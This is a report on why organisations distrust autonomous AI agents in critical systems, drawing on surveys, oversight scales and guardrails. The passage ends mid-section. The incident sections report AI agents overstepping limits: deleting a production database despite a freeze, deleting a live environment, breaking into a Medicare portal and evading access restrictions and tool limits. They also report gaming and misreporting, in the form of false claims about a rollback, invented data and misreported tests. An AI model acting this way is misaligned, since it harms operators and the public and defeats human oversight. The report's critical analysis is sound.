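# Customer distrust of autonomous AI agents in critical systems, and which guardrails reduce it

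## What does it mean to let an AI agent run a critical system?

An autonomous AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions through software tools or controls. Companies have begun to use these agents on the systems they depend on most, including telephone and data networks, data centres, production databases and industrial plant. Many organisations that could use an agent will let it diagnose a problem but want a person to approve the repair. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. At least one major cloud provider has already gone well beyond those limits.

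### From advice to action

Much of the AI in network operations only advises engineers. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a typical program called RCACopilot. It analyzes diagnostic data from a cloud failure, predicts the type of cause and produces a report. Engineers read the report and decide what to do.

An AI agent is usually built around a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, connected to tools it can operate, outside data, a memory and a planning routine. Its owner sets a goal such as "minimise downtime for this server" and lets the agent choose the steps. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes the state of the system, reasons about it, acts, updates its memory with what happened,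 and starts again. Unlike ordinary automation, which runs steps that somebody wrote in advance, an agent can put together its own sequence of steps. This lets it handle more situations but also makes it harder for its owner to predict.

Suppose a telephone company has bought an agent to look after its network. At 2 a.m., calls and data traffic begin to fail in one region. The agent picks up the alarms, searches the logs of the routers (the machines that direct traffic) and compares them with the changes engineers made that evening. It traces the fault to one line in a router's configuration, the text file that controls where the router sends traffic. The agent has the access rights to correct that line on the live network, which would take about a minute. The engineer on call is asleep and would need perhaps forty minutes to wake up, log in, check the diagnosis and make the same change.

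*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system already in production that comes close to this. It divides the work among four agents. The first classifies the incident and decides whether the system can handle it. The second writes a repair plan with criteria for success and conditions for abandoning it. The third records the state of the equipment and makes the changes step by step. The fourth then checks the network's health and restores the old state if the check fails. For well-understood failures, the system resolves more than 90 percent of incidents without human involvement, in minutes rather than the hours engineers took. In fewer than 5 percent of cases it repaired something that needed no repair, and customers noticed none of those mistakes. Engineers still handle unfamiliar failures.

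The main argument for letting the agent act is speed. Malik points out that a network fault can spread within seconds, while people take minutes or hours to investigate. On the other side, Al-Refai and colleagues warn that errors can build up from one round of the agent's loop to the next, and that some actions cannot be undone. If the 2 a.m. diagnosis is wrong, the agent's first change may produce new symptoms, which it then treats as further evidence about the original fault.

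### What makes a system critical

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) uses the European Union's definition of critical infrastructure as assets or systems essential to vital functions of society, such as health, safety and economic well-being. A company's production database may not qualify under that definition, but its failure can still stop the business. The broader term "critical operational system" covers both, meaning any system whose failure stops a business or service, or endangers people. Such failures are expensive and tend to spread, and fixing the damage can take far longer than making the mistake did.

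An outage at the Canadian operator Rogers in July 2022 had all of these features, although AI played no part in it. According to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), staff were tidying configuration files during an upgrade when they deleted a filter that held back routing information. The information flooded the network's core routers, which crashed within minutes. More than 12 million mobile, internet and business accounts lost service, and emergency calling and electronic payments also failed. Restoring full service took about 26 hours.

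A change that is reversible in principle may not be reversible remotely during an outage. Rogers needed to put the filter back, but its engineers reached their equipment through the core network that had just failed, so the company had to send people to the sites. Staff could not easily phone one another because they used Rogers' own service. They had made several changes that night and did not know which to reverse, and it took them about 14 hours to find the cause.

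A small error can disrupt much of a computer network. *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) used 231 simulated faults on real network layouts. The faults touched less than 1 percent of configuration lines on average, yet they disrupted up to half of what a network was supposed to do. Repairs can cause disruption just as wide, so the researchers counted "regressions", required behaviours that worked before the agent's fix and failed after it. GPT-5 mini, one of the models tested, had a regression rate of 4.4 percent. With a tool for checking its edits in simulation, the rate fell to 1.3 percent, though it also repaired somewhat less. The models tested were small or older, so their scores are no guide to current ones, but for any agent, fixing the fault is still distinct from leaving everything else intact.

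### Whose trust is at stake

In the 2 a.m. example, the customer is the telephone company, because it bought the agent. At least two people there have to decide whether to trust the agent. An executive approves the purchase and is responsible for the budget, the contract and the company's reputation, but rarely looks at individual repairs. The operator, here the on-call engineer, works with the agent every night and sees its mistakes. Operators also have to consider their own position, because they may have to answer for a change they did not make.

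The people who use the telephone network have no say in buying the agent and probably do not know it exists, but they bear the worst of a failure. In September 2025 the Australian operator Optus botched a firewall upgrade after midnight, again through human error. RNZ (2025) reported that the inquiry found at least ten mistakes and that the outage resulted in two deaths. About three quarters of the more than 600 emergency calls made through the affected part of the network failed, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*.

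These groups can reasonably judge the same agent differently, and one person can trust it with some tasks but not others. The engineer may be happy for the agent to restart a failed router but not to change the routing rules. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) argue that "Do people trust AI?" is too broad a question, and that one has to ask which AI people trust and what they trust it to do.

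### Trust, reliance and acceptance

Trust is usually defined as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects it to behave well, and *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) also starts from this definition. Some philosophers object that only people can be trusted in the full sense, since a machine has no goodwill to count on. Everett and colleagues reply that people treat AI systems as things they can trust anyway, so the attitude is worth studying whatever it is called. For an agent on a network, it is enough to define trust as the willingness to risk harm from the agent's actions because one expects it to perform well.

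Trust in this sense is an attitude. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the outcome depend on what the agent does, and acceptance is agreement to let the agent be used at all. The three often go together, but at the telephone company each can occur without the others. The executive may accept the agent because a competitor has one, while privately doubting that it works. The engineer, woken for the sixth time in a week, may press "approve" without reading the plan, and so rely on an agent they do not trust. A colleague may trust the agent completely but never rely on it, because company rules forbid it to act. The callers rely on the agent although they never agreed to its use.

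Researchers have found such gaps outside the example too. Everett and colleagues cite many studies in which people said they trusted an AI system and then did not use it. In a cross-cultural study they also cite, people said they trusted AI advisers less than human ones on moral questions, but changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. Survey answers, sales figures and logs of approved actions therefore measure different things, and a rise in one is weak evidence of a rise in another.

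### Calibrated trust

More trust in AI is not always better. Irlenbusch, an economist who reviewed experiments on trust in AI from 2020 to 2026, argues that the aim should be calibrated reliance, which means relying on AI where it improves decisions and holding back where it is unreliable, biased or insufficiently accountable. Irlenbusch defines under-reliance as rejecting a useful system despite credible evidence that it performs well, and over-reliance as following a system despite evidence that it does not. To tell which is happening, one has to compare what people do with how good the system is, because use or acceptance alone does not show it.

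Suppose, using invented numbers, that at 2 a.m. the agent's repair takes one minute and the engineer's takes forty, and that a wrong change by the agent causes a further outage of 14 hours, or 840 minutes. This example ignores the engineer's own mistakes. If the agent is wrong with probability *p*, the expected outage is 1 + 840*p* minutes, which is less than forty if *p* is below about 4.6 percent. Now suppose that the wrong change brings down the whole national network, which has twenty times as many users as the region. Weighted by users, the expected loss becomes 1 + 16,800*p*, and the agent must be wrong less often than about once in 430 repairs to keep that loss below the engineer's.

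An agent that errs once in a hundred repairs should get the job in the first case but not in the second, even though it is equally reliable in both. Calibrated trust means basing the estimate of *p* on the evidence, but permission to act also depends on how much damage an error could do. A full comparison should also count the engineer's mistakes, since the Rogers and Optus outages show that people make them too.

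Estimates of *p* are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Rogers first rated its seven-phase upgrade as high risk. Because the earlier phases passed without trouble, the company's risk-scoring algorithm rated the sixth as low risk, which excused it from laboratory testing and higher levels of approval. But the sixth phase differed from the earlier ones, and it contained the deletion that crashed the network. People also make the opposite error, and some of this is algorithm aversion, the habit of rejecting an algorithm in favour of a human who performs no better. But an engineer who refuses to let an untested agent edit the core routers is not making a mistake. Irlenbusch adds that resistance can also rest on principle, such as a concern for human agency, in which case no performance record will overcome it.

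### Oversight roles and other guardrails

A guardrail is any limit, check or stop placed around an agent's actions. The most familiar one is a person, who can take several roles in relation to the action. Malik and Sharma and Pursiainen each offer a scale of these roles, but the two scales do not match exactly.

| Oversight role | What happens at 2 a.m. | Malik's level | Sharma and Pursiainen's mode |
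|---|---|---|---|
| Act on advice | The agent sends a diagnosis and the engineer makes the change | Advisory | No equivalent |
| Approve before | The agent prepares the change and waits for the engineer's consent | Supervised | Human in the loop |
| Watch and stop during | The agent makes the change while the engineer watches and can halt it | No equivalent | Human on the loop |
| Review or appeal after | The agent makes the change and the engineer checks the record in the morning | Monitored | No equivalent |
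| None | The agent makes the change and closes the case | Autonomous | Human out of the loop |

The term "monitored" can be misleading, because on Malik's scale a person reviews a change only after the agent has made it. That review, or an appeal by someone the change has harmed, is most useful when the change can still be undone.

The sources also disagree about whether the 2 a.m. repair should need human approval. Sharma and Pursiainen base the decision on a task's consequences. They would require approval before an agent restores or reconfigures services, and would let it act alone mainly in routine operation and on tasks too fast for people, such as balancing load on a power grid within milliseconds. The six cyber security agencies also want human approval for any action "where the cost of error is high", such as a system reset, according to Cybersecurity Dive. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven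 Network Configuration Repair* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from test scores, but newer models have since outperformed the ones it tested.

In Malik's scheme, an agent's track record determines how much freedom it has. It earns more freedom for one category of incident at a time if it keeps up its success rate and engineers seldom overrule it, and it loses that freedom automatically when failures rise. Malik can allow this partly because other guardrails limit the damage. Before each action, the system estimates which services a failure would affect. If there are too many, it blocks the action and calls an engineer.

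Such caps belong to the second family of guardrails, limits that the customer sets on which equipment the agent may touch, which commands it may use, and how many devices it may change at once. In the arithmetic above, they reduce the number that multiplies *p* without changing *p* itself. Sharma and Pursiainen's remaining mode, "human in command", also belongs here, since the person in that role sets goals and boundaries in advance and does not judge each action.

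The third family is independent monitors. These are people, organisations or programs that check what the agent does and are separate from both the agent and its maker. Malik's verification agent would not count, because it is part of the system it verifies. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended using minimal permissions, human approval for high-impact actions and continuous monitoring together. A customer can combine all three families in the same way.

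A guardrail can change how people feel about the agent, how much harm the agent does, or both. If the engineer is half asleep and approves every plan, the approval step may reassure the executive and the regulator without stopping any bad changes. A cap on the number of routers the agent can alter in one night might prevent a national outage even if nobody outside the operations room knows the cap exists.

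## How much do customers distrust these agents?

Most organisations that run critical systems will let AI analyze a problem, but most also want a person to approve its actions. In 2026 surveys, about a sixth to a third of respondents accepted AI acting on important equipment or software without approval, and many more would allow it for selected kinds of change. The surveys' headline figures vary much more widely. Riverbed, which sells network monitoring software, reported in October 2026 that 77 percent of organisations hesitate to let AI decide alone. Cisco, which sells network equipment, reported the same year that 80 percent of network professionals are comfortable with high or full autonomy.

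### Which tasks data centre operators would hand over

The longest series of measurements comes from the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres and surveys their owners and operators every year. From 2022 to 2024 it asked them, as a yes-or-no question, whether they would trust an adequately trained AI system to make operational decisions. The share who said yes fell from 76 percent in 2022 to 64 percent in 2023 and 58 percent in 2024.

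Uptime changed the question in 2025. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2025*, asked 630 operators to select from a list any tasks for which they would "allow AI to make operational decisions in a data center", assuming it had been adequately trained on historical data. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, asked 613 operators the same question in April and May 2026.

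| Task | Would allow it, 2025 | Would allow it, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyze sensor data or prioritise alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Write operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Control equipment, such as cooling settings | 35% | 31% |
| Arrange staffing and shifts | 21% | 24% |
| Change the configuration of equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

The question changed in 2025, so the new figures cannot be used to extend the earlier decline in trust from 76 to 58 percent. In 2024, 42 percent of operators did not say they would trust AI with operational decisions. A year later, only 6 percent said they would not trust it with any task on a list. Trust is unlikely to have risen that much in a year. An operator who would let AI sort alarms but not control the cooling plant had to choose one answer in 2024 but could express both views in 2025.

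In Donnellan and colleagues' figures, trust fell for three tasks in 2026, stayed level for one and rose for two, although they write that it fell across most uses. If both samples were random, chance alone could easily move a share near the middle of the scale by up to five points and the smallest shares by three or four. Every change in the table is about that size or smaller, so the two surveys are weak evidence of any trend. The share of operators who expected AI to lower the risk of human error fell more clearly, from 51 to 40 percent. Donnellan and colleagues think this is part of a reaction to repeated reports of AI mistakes in other businesses.

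In both years, operators' trust falls steeply from the top of the table to the bottom. About seven in ten would let AI read the sensors, three in ten would let it adjust the cooling, and one in six would let it reconfigure electrical or mechanical equipment. Doubts about the data do not seem to explain the drop, since in 2026 more than 90 percent of operators, on average, were very or mostly confident in the data their sensors and software collect.

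The lowest figures need some care, because respondents were partly judging products that did not exist. In *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*, Uptime analyst Smolaks (2025) listed commercial software for every task except fully automatic configuration, for which Smolaks knew of no example. But Vigilent has sold machine-learning controls for cooling since 2008, so the 31 percent for cooling control is a judgement on a technology that operators can buy.

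Some of those who refused may also have pictured an AI with no preset limits. Donnellan and colleagues describe the cooling task as setting parameters within ranges fixed in advance, but the label on their chart mentions only "system setpoints". Uptime did not specify a type of AI either, so the answers cover both older control software and agents built on language models. Donnellan and colleagues expect the results to change as operators gain experience with specialist tools, because many now rely on reports about consumer chatbots.

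Business leaders outside data centres also trust agents with some tasks more than others. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders in July 2025. According to Fortune (2025), 43 percent trusted agents only with limited or routine operational tasks, and 39 percent restricted them to supervised uses or processes outside the core business. Workato, which sells automation software, and Amazon Web Services sponsored the survey.

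### Comfortable with autonomy, if someone approves

Riverbed's and Cisco's results seem to conflict mostly because their respondents agreed to different things. *Australian firms see AI IT gains but still demand oversight* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Riverbed surveyed 1,200 business decision-makers, IT leaders and technical specialists in seven countries. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the survey's two main results: 90 percent of companies want to move towards autonomous IT operations within two years, and 77 percent say their own organisation hesitates to let AI make an operational decision without human approval.

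Those two results are compatible because most respondents did not take "autonomous" to mean unsupervised. Most wanted AI to propose a course of action while people oversee the key decisions, and only a minority wanted IT that manages itself.

Cisco's *The Impact of Agentic AI on Network Operations* (2026), a preview of a longer report, states that 80 percent of operators were "on board for high or full AI autonomy" on production networks, the live networks that carry a business's traffic. According to Desmond (2026), in *80% of network pros are OK with giving AI an autonomous role*, that total includes 56 percent who would grant AI an autonomous role only if a human approves its actions and 24 percent who would accept it with no human oversight.

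An agent that prepares the 2 a.m. repair and waits for the engineer's consent would satisfy the 56 percent, but Malik's scale classes it as supervised, not autonomous. By that standard, 24 percent of Cisco's respondents favoured autonomy and 76 percent did not go that far, which is close to the 77 percent Riverbed found hesitating. The similarity is partly coincidence, because Cisco asked how comfortable respondents were with agents in networks, while Riverbed asked them to describe their organisation and covered IT operations in general. An engineer may be keener on agents than their company is.

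Survey answers also depend on whether the question allows exceptions. Desmond reports another Cisco result, that 82 percent of respondents were comfortable letting AI make certain categories of production changes on its own. At least 58 percent must therefore accept some unapproved changes but not an agent without oversight in general. Riverbed's published question didn't offer that middle position, so a company that lets AI restart a failed server but not alter a firewall could truthfully report that it hesitates.

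Cisco's summary is also hard to reconcile with its own numbers. The company writes that its conditions for trust, which include approval gates, were "unanimous across all 1,396 respondents". That would include the 24 percent who endorsed autonomy with no human oversight, so either Cisco used "unanimous" loosely or some respondents gave inconsistent answers. There is some doubt about the sample too. Desmond and Открытые системы's *ИИ-агенты помогают управлять все более сложными сетями* (2026), a Russian trade article, both put it at 1,000 IT and network operations leaders. The article adds that Cisco commissioned the research firm Omdia to carry out the survey.

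Riverbed's finding also changed in the retelling. *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026), the Agile Brand Guide's repost of the company's press release, has a headline in which 77 percent "require" human approval. Kobie (2026), in *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations*, writes that 77 percent of respondents said their organisation did not want to let AI decide without human approval. Both claims are stronger than the hesitation Riverbed reported, because a company can hesitate and then go ahead.

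Consultants also use "autonomous" loosely. Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) reports that 61 percent of leaders expect most of their agents to be "generally autonomous" within four years, but its definition includes human oversight. A percentage "in favour of autonomy" is therefore of little use for estimating how many firms would let an agent change a live system alone.

The table below sets out the answers that come closest to that question. It leaves out the respondents who want autonomy with approval.

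| Survey and where its figures come from | Who answered | What they would accept | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime 2026, Donnellan and colleagues | 613 data centre operators | AI changes the configuration of equipment | 16% |
| Uptime 2026, Donnellan and colleagues | 613 data centre operators | AI controls equipment such as cooling | 31% |
| Riverbed 2026, Pogorelec | 1,200 business leaders, IT leaders and specialists | The organisation does not hesitate to let AI decide without approval | At most 23% |
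| Cisco 2026, Desmond | 1,000 IT and network operations leaders | AI acts on the network with no human oversight | 24% |
| Cisco 2026, Desmond | 1,000 IT and network operations leaders | AI makes some kinds of production change alone | 82% |

Satisfaction with AI does little to remove customers' hesitation. Lagonsin reports that 93 percent of Riverbed's Australian respondents said AI in IT operations was meeting or exceeding their goals for return on investment, compared with 91 percent worldwide. Yet 84 percent of the Australians said their organisation was hesitant to let AI make operational decisions without approval, also above the worldwide figure. Customers may be satisfied because AI gives them good advice, which doesn't show them how it would behave if it could make changes itself.

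### Executives and the people who run the systems

The telephone company's distinction between the executive who buys the agent and the engineer who works beside it also appears in these surveys. In Riverbed's sample, technical specialists favoured supervision more than business and IT leaders did, and fewer of them expected autonomous IT to become their company's operating model. They were also less confident that their company's governance of AI works. Leaders rated the organisation's data more highly than did the specialists who handle it every day. Pogorelec gives no percentages for these differences, so their size is unclear.

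A rough estimate from a survey by the technology news site VentureBeat shows a similar gap between people with the final say over AI purchases and other respondents. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports how many respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said their organisation either allows certain production changes without human review or is building systems to allow them within a year. In July 2026 the figure was 75 percent overall, but 88 percent among those with the final say, who made up 44 percent of all respondents. If they made up the same share of respondents at organisations with agents, the figure for everyone else was about 65 percent. In August the figure was 61 percent for the final decision-makers and, by the same calculation, about 50 percent for the rest.

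The rest are not all engineers, so this is only an approximate comparison between buyers and users. But the difference is in the same direction as in Riverbed's result, so recruiting more senior people can raise a survey's acceptance figure. Cisco surveyed leaders in IT and network operations. Uptime surveyed owners and operators of data centres, many of whom work close to the equipment, and found only 16 percent willing to let AI reconfigure it. The surveys also cover different subjects, and a bad command to a power system can damage hardware, so we can't attribute the whole gap to who answered.

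None of these surveys compared the answers with how well the agents performed, so the gap between specialists and leaders does not show whose trust better matches that performance. Specialists may be warier because they know about failures that leaders never hear of, would have to answer for the agent's changes, or fear for their jobs.

Company size may matter too. For Riverbed's previous survey, in July 2025, Coleman Parkes Research questioned 1,200 people in the same three kinds of role, at organisations with an average annual revenue of $2.2 billion (Riverbed, 2025). If Riverbed drew its 2026 sample in the same way, its results describe large organisations with a great deal to lose from an outage, and may not apply to a small firm with two administrators and no night shift.

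### Did trust collapse in the summer of 2026?

VentureBeat's survey attracted attention because its main figure fell from 75 percent in July to 56 percent in August. Among respondents at organisations with agents, the share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 percent over the same month. Plumb calls that rise statistically significant.

The 56 percent combines the 32 percent who already let specific low-risk agents or changes go live after automated tests alone and the 24 percent who were working towards it. These figures exclude the 16 percent of respondents whose organisations had no autonomous agents. Of all 140 respondents, 27 percent allowed unreviewed changes, 20 percent were working towards them and 35 percent ruled them out for the foreseeable future.

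Plumb considers whether a change in the mix of respondents could explain the drop, but that change should have raised the result. Final decision-makers, the more permissive group, grew from 44 percent of the sample in July to 53 percent in August. If each group had kept its July opinions, the overall August figure would have been about 77 percent. It was 56 percent, and the figure among decision-makers had fallen by 27 points.

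That rules out one explanation, but the more general problem remains that different people answered each month, and that they chose to take part. A significance test accounts for chance variation in a random sample, but not for a change in which readers choose to answer a questionnaire about AI agents.

The July and August groups seem to have differed in other ways too. The share using OpenAI's own testing tools rose from 31 to 59 percent between the two surveys, and so many organisations are unlikely to have adopted the same product in four weeks. There was also a strange jump between June and July, when the share of organisations that fully trusted automated tests of their agents nearly tripled, according to VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*.

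The June result makes the fall from July to August look less dramatic. In *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap*, VentureBeat reported that 66 percent of its 157 respondents in June allowed some unreviewed production changes or were building towards them. The figure was 75 percent in July and 56 percent in August. Chance could produce the ten-point difference between June and August in samples of this size. VentureBeat called the June results directional rather than precise.

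The August answers are better read as a snapshot of a divided group. A little over half were using or building deployment without human review, and about two fifths intended to keep a person in the process. The answers are also about releasing software changes after automated testing, which an organisation might allow for a customer-service agent, where a bad version can be withdrawn, but refuse for a network or a power supply.

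### What the sponsors sell

Most of the organisations that paid for these surveys sell products that the results make attractive. Cisco sells tools for agent-run networks under the name AgenticOps. Its preview describes companies facing about 4,100 alerts a day, of which a typical practitioner can close 21, and then presents autonomy as already accepted by the industry. Riverbed sells software that gives companies visibility into their networks and applications. In its survey, 96 percent of respondents said such visibility matters for AI in IT, but only 17 percent had it unified across networks, applications, endpoints and cloud.

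There is no sign that either company invented its numbers, and their results on the comparable question are almost the same. Their interests are clearer in their choice of headline. Cisco added the 56 percent who want human approval to the 24 percent who do not, and called the total a consensus for autonomy. It could have reported from the same answers that three quarters of network leaders would not accept an agent without oversight.

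Tom Foottit, who works at Cisco, gave a more cautious account of its customers. He told RCR Wireless' *The Agentic Network* (2026) in July that most of them want to see a recommendation and validate it before they put it into their network. He was talking mainly about telecom operators, for whom an outage can cut off emergency calls, so these customers may not be the ones surveyed. But his account goes against Cisco's commercial interest, and it fits the detailed figures better than the headline does.

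Uptime has a weaker stake in the answer because it does not sell the agents or the monitoring software, though it does sell certification and reviews to data centres, which gives it a reason to emphasise risk. It also published its exact question and how many people answered it. Its figures are therefore the most useful of these for judging what operators would permit, though they are the least specific to agents.

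### What firms already let agents do

A company's survey answer is a poor guide to its practice if the company has never had to make the decision. Only 32 percent of the agent-deploying organisations in VentureBeat's August sample were already releasing some changes without review. The other 24 percent in the headline figure planned to, and plans in this field often slip. IEEE ComSoc's *IDC Survey of Networking Leaders* describes April 2026 research in which organisations that had expected to move to more advanced uses of AI largely had not done so. The same caution applies to the 84 percent of Cisco's respondents who expect to be working in an AI-led way within twelve months.

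Reports of present use are stronger evidence, but "in production" can mean several things. Desmond writes that 51 percent of Cisco's respondents use agents in production to take corrective action in real time, but Cisco's preview applies that figure only to organisations that use AI. Three quarters of respondents used AI for network operations, so the share of all respondents would be about 38 percent. ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* (2026), a software vendor's survey, also found 51 percent with agents in production, yet its commentary describes truly agentic AI as rare.

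An agent can also be in production while a person checks nearly everything it does. *The pulse of agentic AI in 2026* (2026), from Dynatrace, another seller of monitoring software, is one of the few surveys to measure this directly. It found that people verify 69 percent of the decisions agents make. According to Dynatrace's summary of the results, 45 percent of organisations have trouble defining when an agent may act alone and when it needs approval. In those organisations, the level of oversight may depend less on a considered view of the risk than on who set up the project.

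The consultancy Avanade, which earns money by helping companies adopt AI, reports much looser oversight. Avanade and the research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 people, and over half said their AI already acts without routine review. This may be consistent with Dynatrace's findings, because a company can leave most of its AI's small actions unchecked and still inspect every change to a database. People may also step in when something looks wrong, even if they don't review the AI routinely. The survey shows that unreviewed AI is common in business, but not how much of it runs critical systems.

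*Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes two companies where agents do a great deal of work by themselves but people take the actions that have consequences. At Duke Energy, an American utility, agents coordinate engineering simulations for planning the electricity grid, and engineers review the results and make the decisions. At DBS, a bank in Singapore, chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents help to prepare credit memos, and people are responsible for the final analysis. Lorica warns that most published results come from vendors or from the companies themselves.

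The cloud provider that Malik describes goes much further and lets its agents repair familiar faults on their own. It built its own system and can measure how well it performs, which most customers of an agent vendor cannot do. According to Pogorelec, 51 percent of Riverbed's respondents say they lack enough oversight of how their agents perform. For these companies, human approval substitutes for evidence of how well the agents work.

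Testing before release does not fully supply that evidence either. In VentureBeat's August survey, 61 percent of respondents whose organisations test AI before release reported at least one case in the past year where an agent or other language-model feature passed internal tests and then caused a failure customers noticed. The figure was about half in June, according to Machine Learning Times, and just under half in July. These figures do not measure how often agents fail. A firm that releases a hundred features is more likely to have at least one such failure than a firm that releases two, even if its tests are better, and the question also covered features that take no actions of their own.

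VentureBeat found in July that organisations that had suffered such a failure were the most likely to remove human approval from the process. The firms that use agents most heavily may have both more failures and more automation. A failure may also have led some organisations to improve their tests and then trust those tests more. Either way, how often an organisation's agents have failed does not directly determine what it permits them to do.

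## Which reasons for distrust are well founded?

Documented incidents support six technical reasons for caution about autonomous agents. An agent may do something nobody can undo, have more access than its task needs, read its instructions too broadly, misreport what it did, behave in ways that testing did not reveal, or change a system that neither it nor its owner can see well. Most of the known incidents did little damage, and several happened during AI companies' own tests. But a similar mistake in a critical system can cause a very large loss. An agent that is nearly always right still costs more than it saves if one action in ten thousand causes an expensive enough outage.

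### A deleted database and a false report

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent and describing the project day by day on X. In the second week the agent wiped the application's production database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent several times not to change anything without permission.

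Lemkin found the loss while working with the agent and made it public almost immediately. The agent wrote that it had deleted the data and that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. He said the agent had also filled a database with about 4,000 invented people and misreported the results of software tests. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically keep development databases separate from production ones.

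The freeze failed because it existed only as text in a conversation. The agent could still run the command, so only its own reading of the instruction protected the data. A customer who writes "do not touch the core routers" in a prompt faces the same risk if the agent's account can log in to those routers.

The false report about the rollback could have done more harm than the deletion, because someone who believed it might have spent weeks rebuilding records that were still recoverable. During a network outage, the on-call engineer has minutes to decide whether to reverse a change, and may have little information beyond the agent's summary.

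When Replit's agent was asked to explain its actions, it said it had "panicked". Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish explanations that only rationalise an outcome afterwards from those that give testable evidence of why an agent acted, and the agent's answer is of the first kind. The database's record of which commands ran, and when, is much better evidence.

Lemkin's data could be restored because a usable earlier copy existed. Many actions cannot be reversed this way. For example, a company cannot use a backup to recall a payment that has cleared or undo the damage to a pump that has run dry. Even a successful restoration may lose whatever people entered after the last backup.

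### Access the task did not need

At least one large cloud provider has confirmed an outage that involved an agent, though it denies that the agent was to blame. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers at Amazon Web Services had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a live system in December 2025. The agent chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, and a 13-hour interruption followed. Amazon replied that the interruption affected a single service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its mainland China regions. It attributed the interruption to user error because the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

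Customers still have reason for concern after Amazon's explanation. The agent had an engineer's access, which was far broader than the repair required. Many engineers have more access than they need but never use the excess, because they would find it absurd to delete a live environment to fix a small fault. An agent that tries whatever might complete its task is more likely to use that extra access. Better access control would have prevented the outage, so this is one of the easier reasons for distrust to fix, but the customer has to set the permissions correctly before the agent starts work.

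A list of permissions also understates what a capable agent can reach. In June 2026, OpenAI was running an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages that the Australian government later released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian time on 19 June, it turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

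The agent found that it could run commands on the portal's server through the page for public reports, without an account or password. It retrieved some non-public data, read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or login details, or deleted anything. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the agent reached four Australian government systems.

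The known damage was therefore slight, but it should worry customers that the task was so ordinary. Nobody had asked the agent to test the portal's security, and it broke in to get data held behind the portal. The missing safeguards make the case less typical of the products that companies buy, and OpenAI does not say whether its public models would have behaved the same way. A customer can still conclude that an agent can reach any badly secured system on the same network, whether or not anyone has granted it access.

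### Eighty-four days

OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach when it happened. After a separate incident in July involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI reviewed billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach.

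The Australian side then added to the delay. OpenAI had sent its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public. The agency's staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. According to Information Age, the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

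Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, and that the company conceded it had botched the handling.

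For about eight weeks, OpenAI's monitoring failed to detect what its agent had done, and for another four OpenAI knew but failed to tell the agency. A customer can reduce the first delay by keeping its own records of what an agent does on its systems. It has less control over the second, because a vendor may find a fault while working for somebody else and decide for itself when to disclose it.

Some kinds of damage are much easier to notice than others. If an agent cuts off a region's telephone service, the operator will know within minutes, and Lemkin soon saw that the records were gone. Less obvious actions are more dangerous in that no one may notice them. An agent might read a file it should not have, or remove a filter that matters only during the next upgrade, without any visible sign.

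### Instructions read too broadly

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes similar cases, covering four kinds of behaviour by the company's Claude models on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when they should not have, bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of their own browsing tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

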